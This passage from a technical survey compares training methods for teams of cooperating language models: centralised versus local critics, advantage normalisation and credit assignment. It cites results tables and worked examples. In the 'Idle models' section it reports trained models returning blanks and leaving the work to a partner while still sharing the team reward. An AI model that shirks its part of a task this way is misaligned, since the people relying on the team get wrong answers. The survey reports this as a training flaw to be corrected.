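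On the writing tasks, both models receive the same source text and respond once, so a local critic lacks very little information, and its scores are close to those of a centralised critic. On the coding task, one model writes a helper function and the other writes the main function, and a bug in either can break the whole program. A local critic does not receive the partner's code, so it cannot predict such a failure. Runs with a local critic began to oscillate late in training and ended below the 62.5% that the same two models reached without training when one wrote after the other.

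Liu and colleagues attribute the result to non-stationarity, since a local critic's targets shift whenever the partner's policy changes. Missing information would also explain the result, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. Their one-step advantage, which is GAE with $\lambda = 0$, probably widened the gap because it relies on the critic far more than the $\lambda = 0.95$ common in PPO.

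The test sets are also small. The 16-point gap in coding is between two and three problems out of 16, and the 24-point gap on the letter-building task was measured on only two structures. The gap goes in the same direction on all three of the longer tasks, so the effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

MAGRPO reached the same final performance on the coding task as the method with a centralised critic, although it took about 5,000 steps to converge instead of 2,000. It still used less than half the GPU time, since it had no critic to train.

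For the naive extension, the study's largest limitation is that its models did not receive each other's text. Between turns, they got feedback from tests or from the game. If the main model's prompt had included the helper function, its own critic would have received it too, and the gap might have been smaller. The study therefore compares something like IPPO with something like MAPPO, using a simpler update than PPO's. None of the other studies here makes this comparison for models that exchange messages, so the value of a centralised critic in that case is unknown.

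*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) trains pairs of language models that send each other messages. In the tool tasks, one model can only inspect a simulated phone or file system and the other can only change it, so the first must report what it finds before the second can act. All the trained teams have a centralised critic. The proposed method adds a small network that keeps a running summary of the situation for each model. During training, this network also learns to predict hidden facts and the partner's next action.

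| Task | Test items | One trained model | Team, centralised critic | Team, critic and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather resources | 7 | 70.1% | 78.4% | 92.8% |
| Build a bridge | 3 | 30.1% | 80.6% | 94.4% |
| Search in several languages | 30 | 51.9% | 45.1% | 53.2% |
| Search several sources | 15 | 19.7% | 47.6% | 58.5% |
| Operate a phone | 15 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 77.5% |
| Edit a file system | 13 | 66.9% | 58.9% | 73.0% |

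There is no version with local critics, so the table cannot show what centralising the critic contributed. The summaries go to the policies as well as the critic, so the last column does not isolate the effect of a better critic either. The single model, which could both inspect and edit, beat the plain team on file editing and on the multilingual search. In the file system, the editor could use only what its partner had reported a turn earlier, and that delay hurt performance more than the division of labour helped.

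### Idle models and unstable updates

When a team shares one reward, a model can do nothing and still be rewarded. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) documents this in teams trained with *ReMA* (2025), in which one model directs the reasoning and another carries it out. After training, the second model often returned blanks at intermediate steps, leaving the work to its partner, and the final answers were wrong. Blocking attention to the second model's steps also changed the later reasoning far less than blocking attention to its partner's steps, which was not the case before training.

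The reward corrects such habits slowly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the team succeeds 70% of the time when one model returns a blank and 72% when it attempts the task. The difference is 0.02, while a single reward has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so the model needs about 1,000 samples of each behaviour before the difference is as large as its standard error. If the attempts sometimes confuse the partner, the blank may even be the better response to that partner. The pair is then stuck in a poor joint habit, and a more accurate critic would only reinforce it.

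A two-turn model of debate in *MAPoRL* shows that language models can still face a stag hunt, in which each may choose the safe option even though both would do better by cooperating. Suppose a tentative contribution earns 0.4 at once, a conventional answer earns 0.6, and a joint solution, which needs both models to contribute, earns 1. Contributing is then worthwhile only if the partner contributes at least half the time.

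Training can also become unstable, and *Dr. MAS* (2026) traces one cause to normalising all the models' advantages together. Suppose two responses by model 1 earn 0.9 and 0.7 and two by model 2 earn 0.3 and 0.1. This can happen even with a shared reward, for example if model 2 acts mostly in attempts that are already going badly. Measured against the pooled average of 0.5, both of model 1's responses have positive advantages and both of model 2's have negative ones. With separate averages, each model's better response gets +0.1 and its worse one −0.1. The pooled average is still a valid baseline over many samples, but it adds a lot of noise to each update. In the paper's ablation, pooled normalisation gave unstable training and slow improvement, while separate means and standard deviations gave the best final results. With one 8-billion-parameter model playing all roles, this method scored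 54.8% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, against 50.0% for AT-GRPO.

*MoRSE* (2026) reports a more severe case in a system where tasks can take different routes through a team. When the researchers compared attempts across routes, the training objective, which should stay near zero, fell to about −11.5 before partly recovering. It stayed within 0.05 of zero when they compared attempts only within each route.

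### Dividing the credit

Most proposed remedies try to work out what each model contributed. One approach is unusually practical with text, because a team whose whole history is a transcript can restart from any message, while a robot team cannot return the world to an earlier moment. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) values a message by replacing it with alternatives and letting the team continue from each. In the planning example, repeated continuations would succeed 80% of the time from the good plan and 20% from the bad one. The planner would then get +0.3 for its good plan in attempt 3, where GRPO gave it −0.5. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the computation required grows with the length of the transcript and the number of messages.

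Other methods estimate the same comparison with less computation. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) builds a baseline for each role, often from responses the training run has already sampled. *COSAC* (2026) treats the team reward as a sum of contributions from models that act in a fixed order, and removes the part that earlier models account for. It converged faster than common critic-free methods on reasoning and coding tasks. However, it covers only a single pass through the team and requires sorting free-form text into categories designed for each task.

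Other systems give each role its own training signal. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025), a main model can call a helper model any number of times, and each model has its own advantages and objective. *UnityMAS-O* (2026) returns to PPO-style training because this can handle dense, delayed or role-specific rewards without needing groups of comparable responses. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) also describes a method in which a language model receives the whole team's transcript and writes an assessment of each member. This model has a centralised view but, unlike MAPPO's critic, is used to divide the reward between the team's models.
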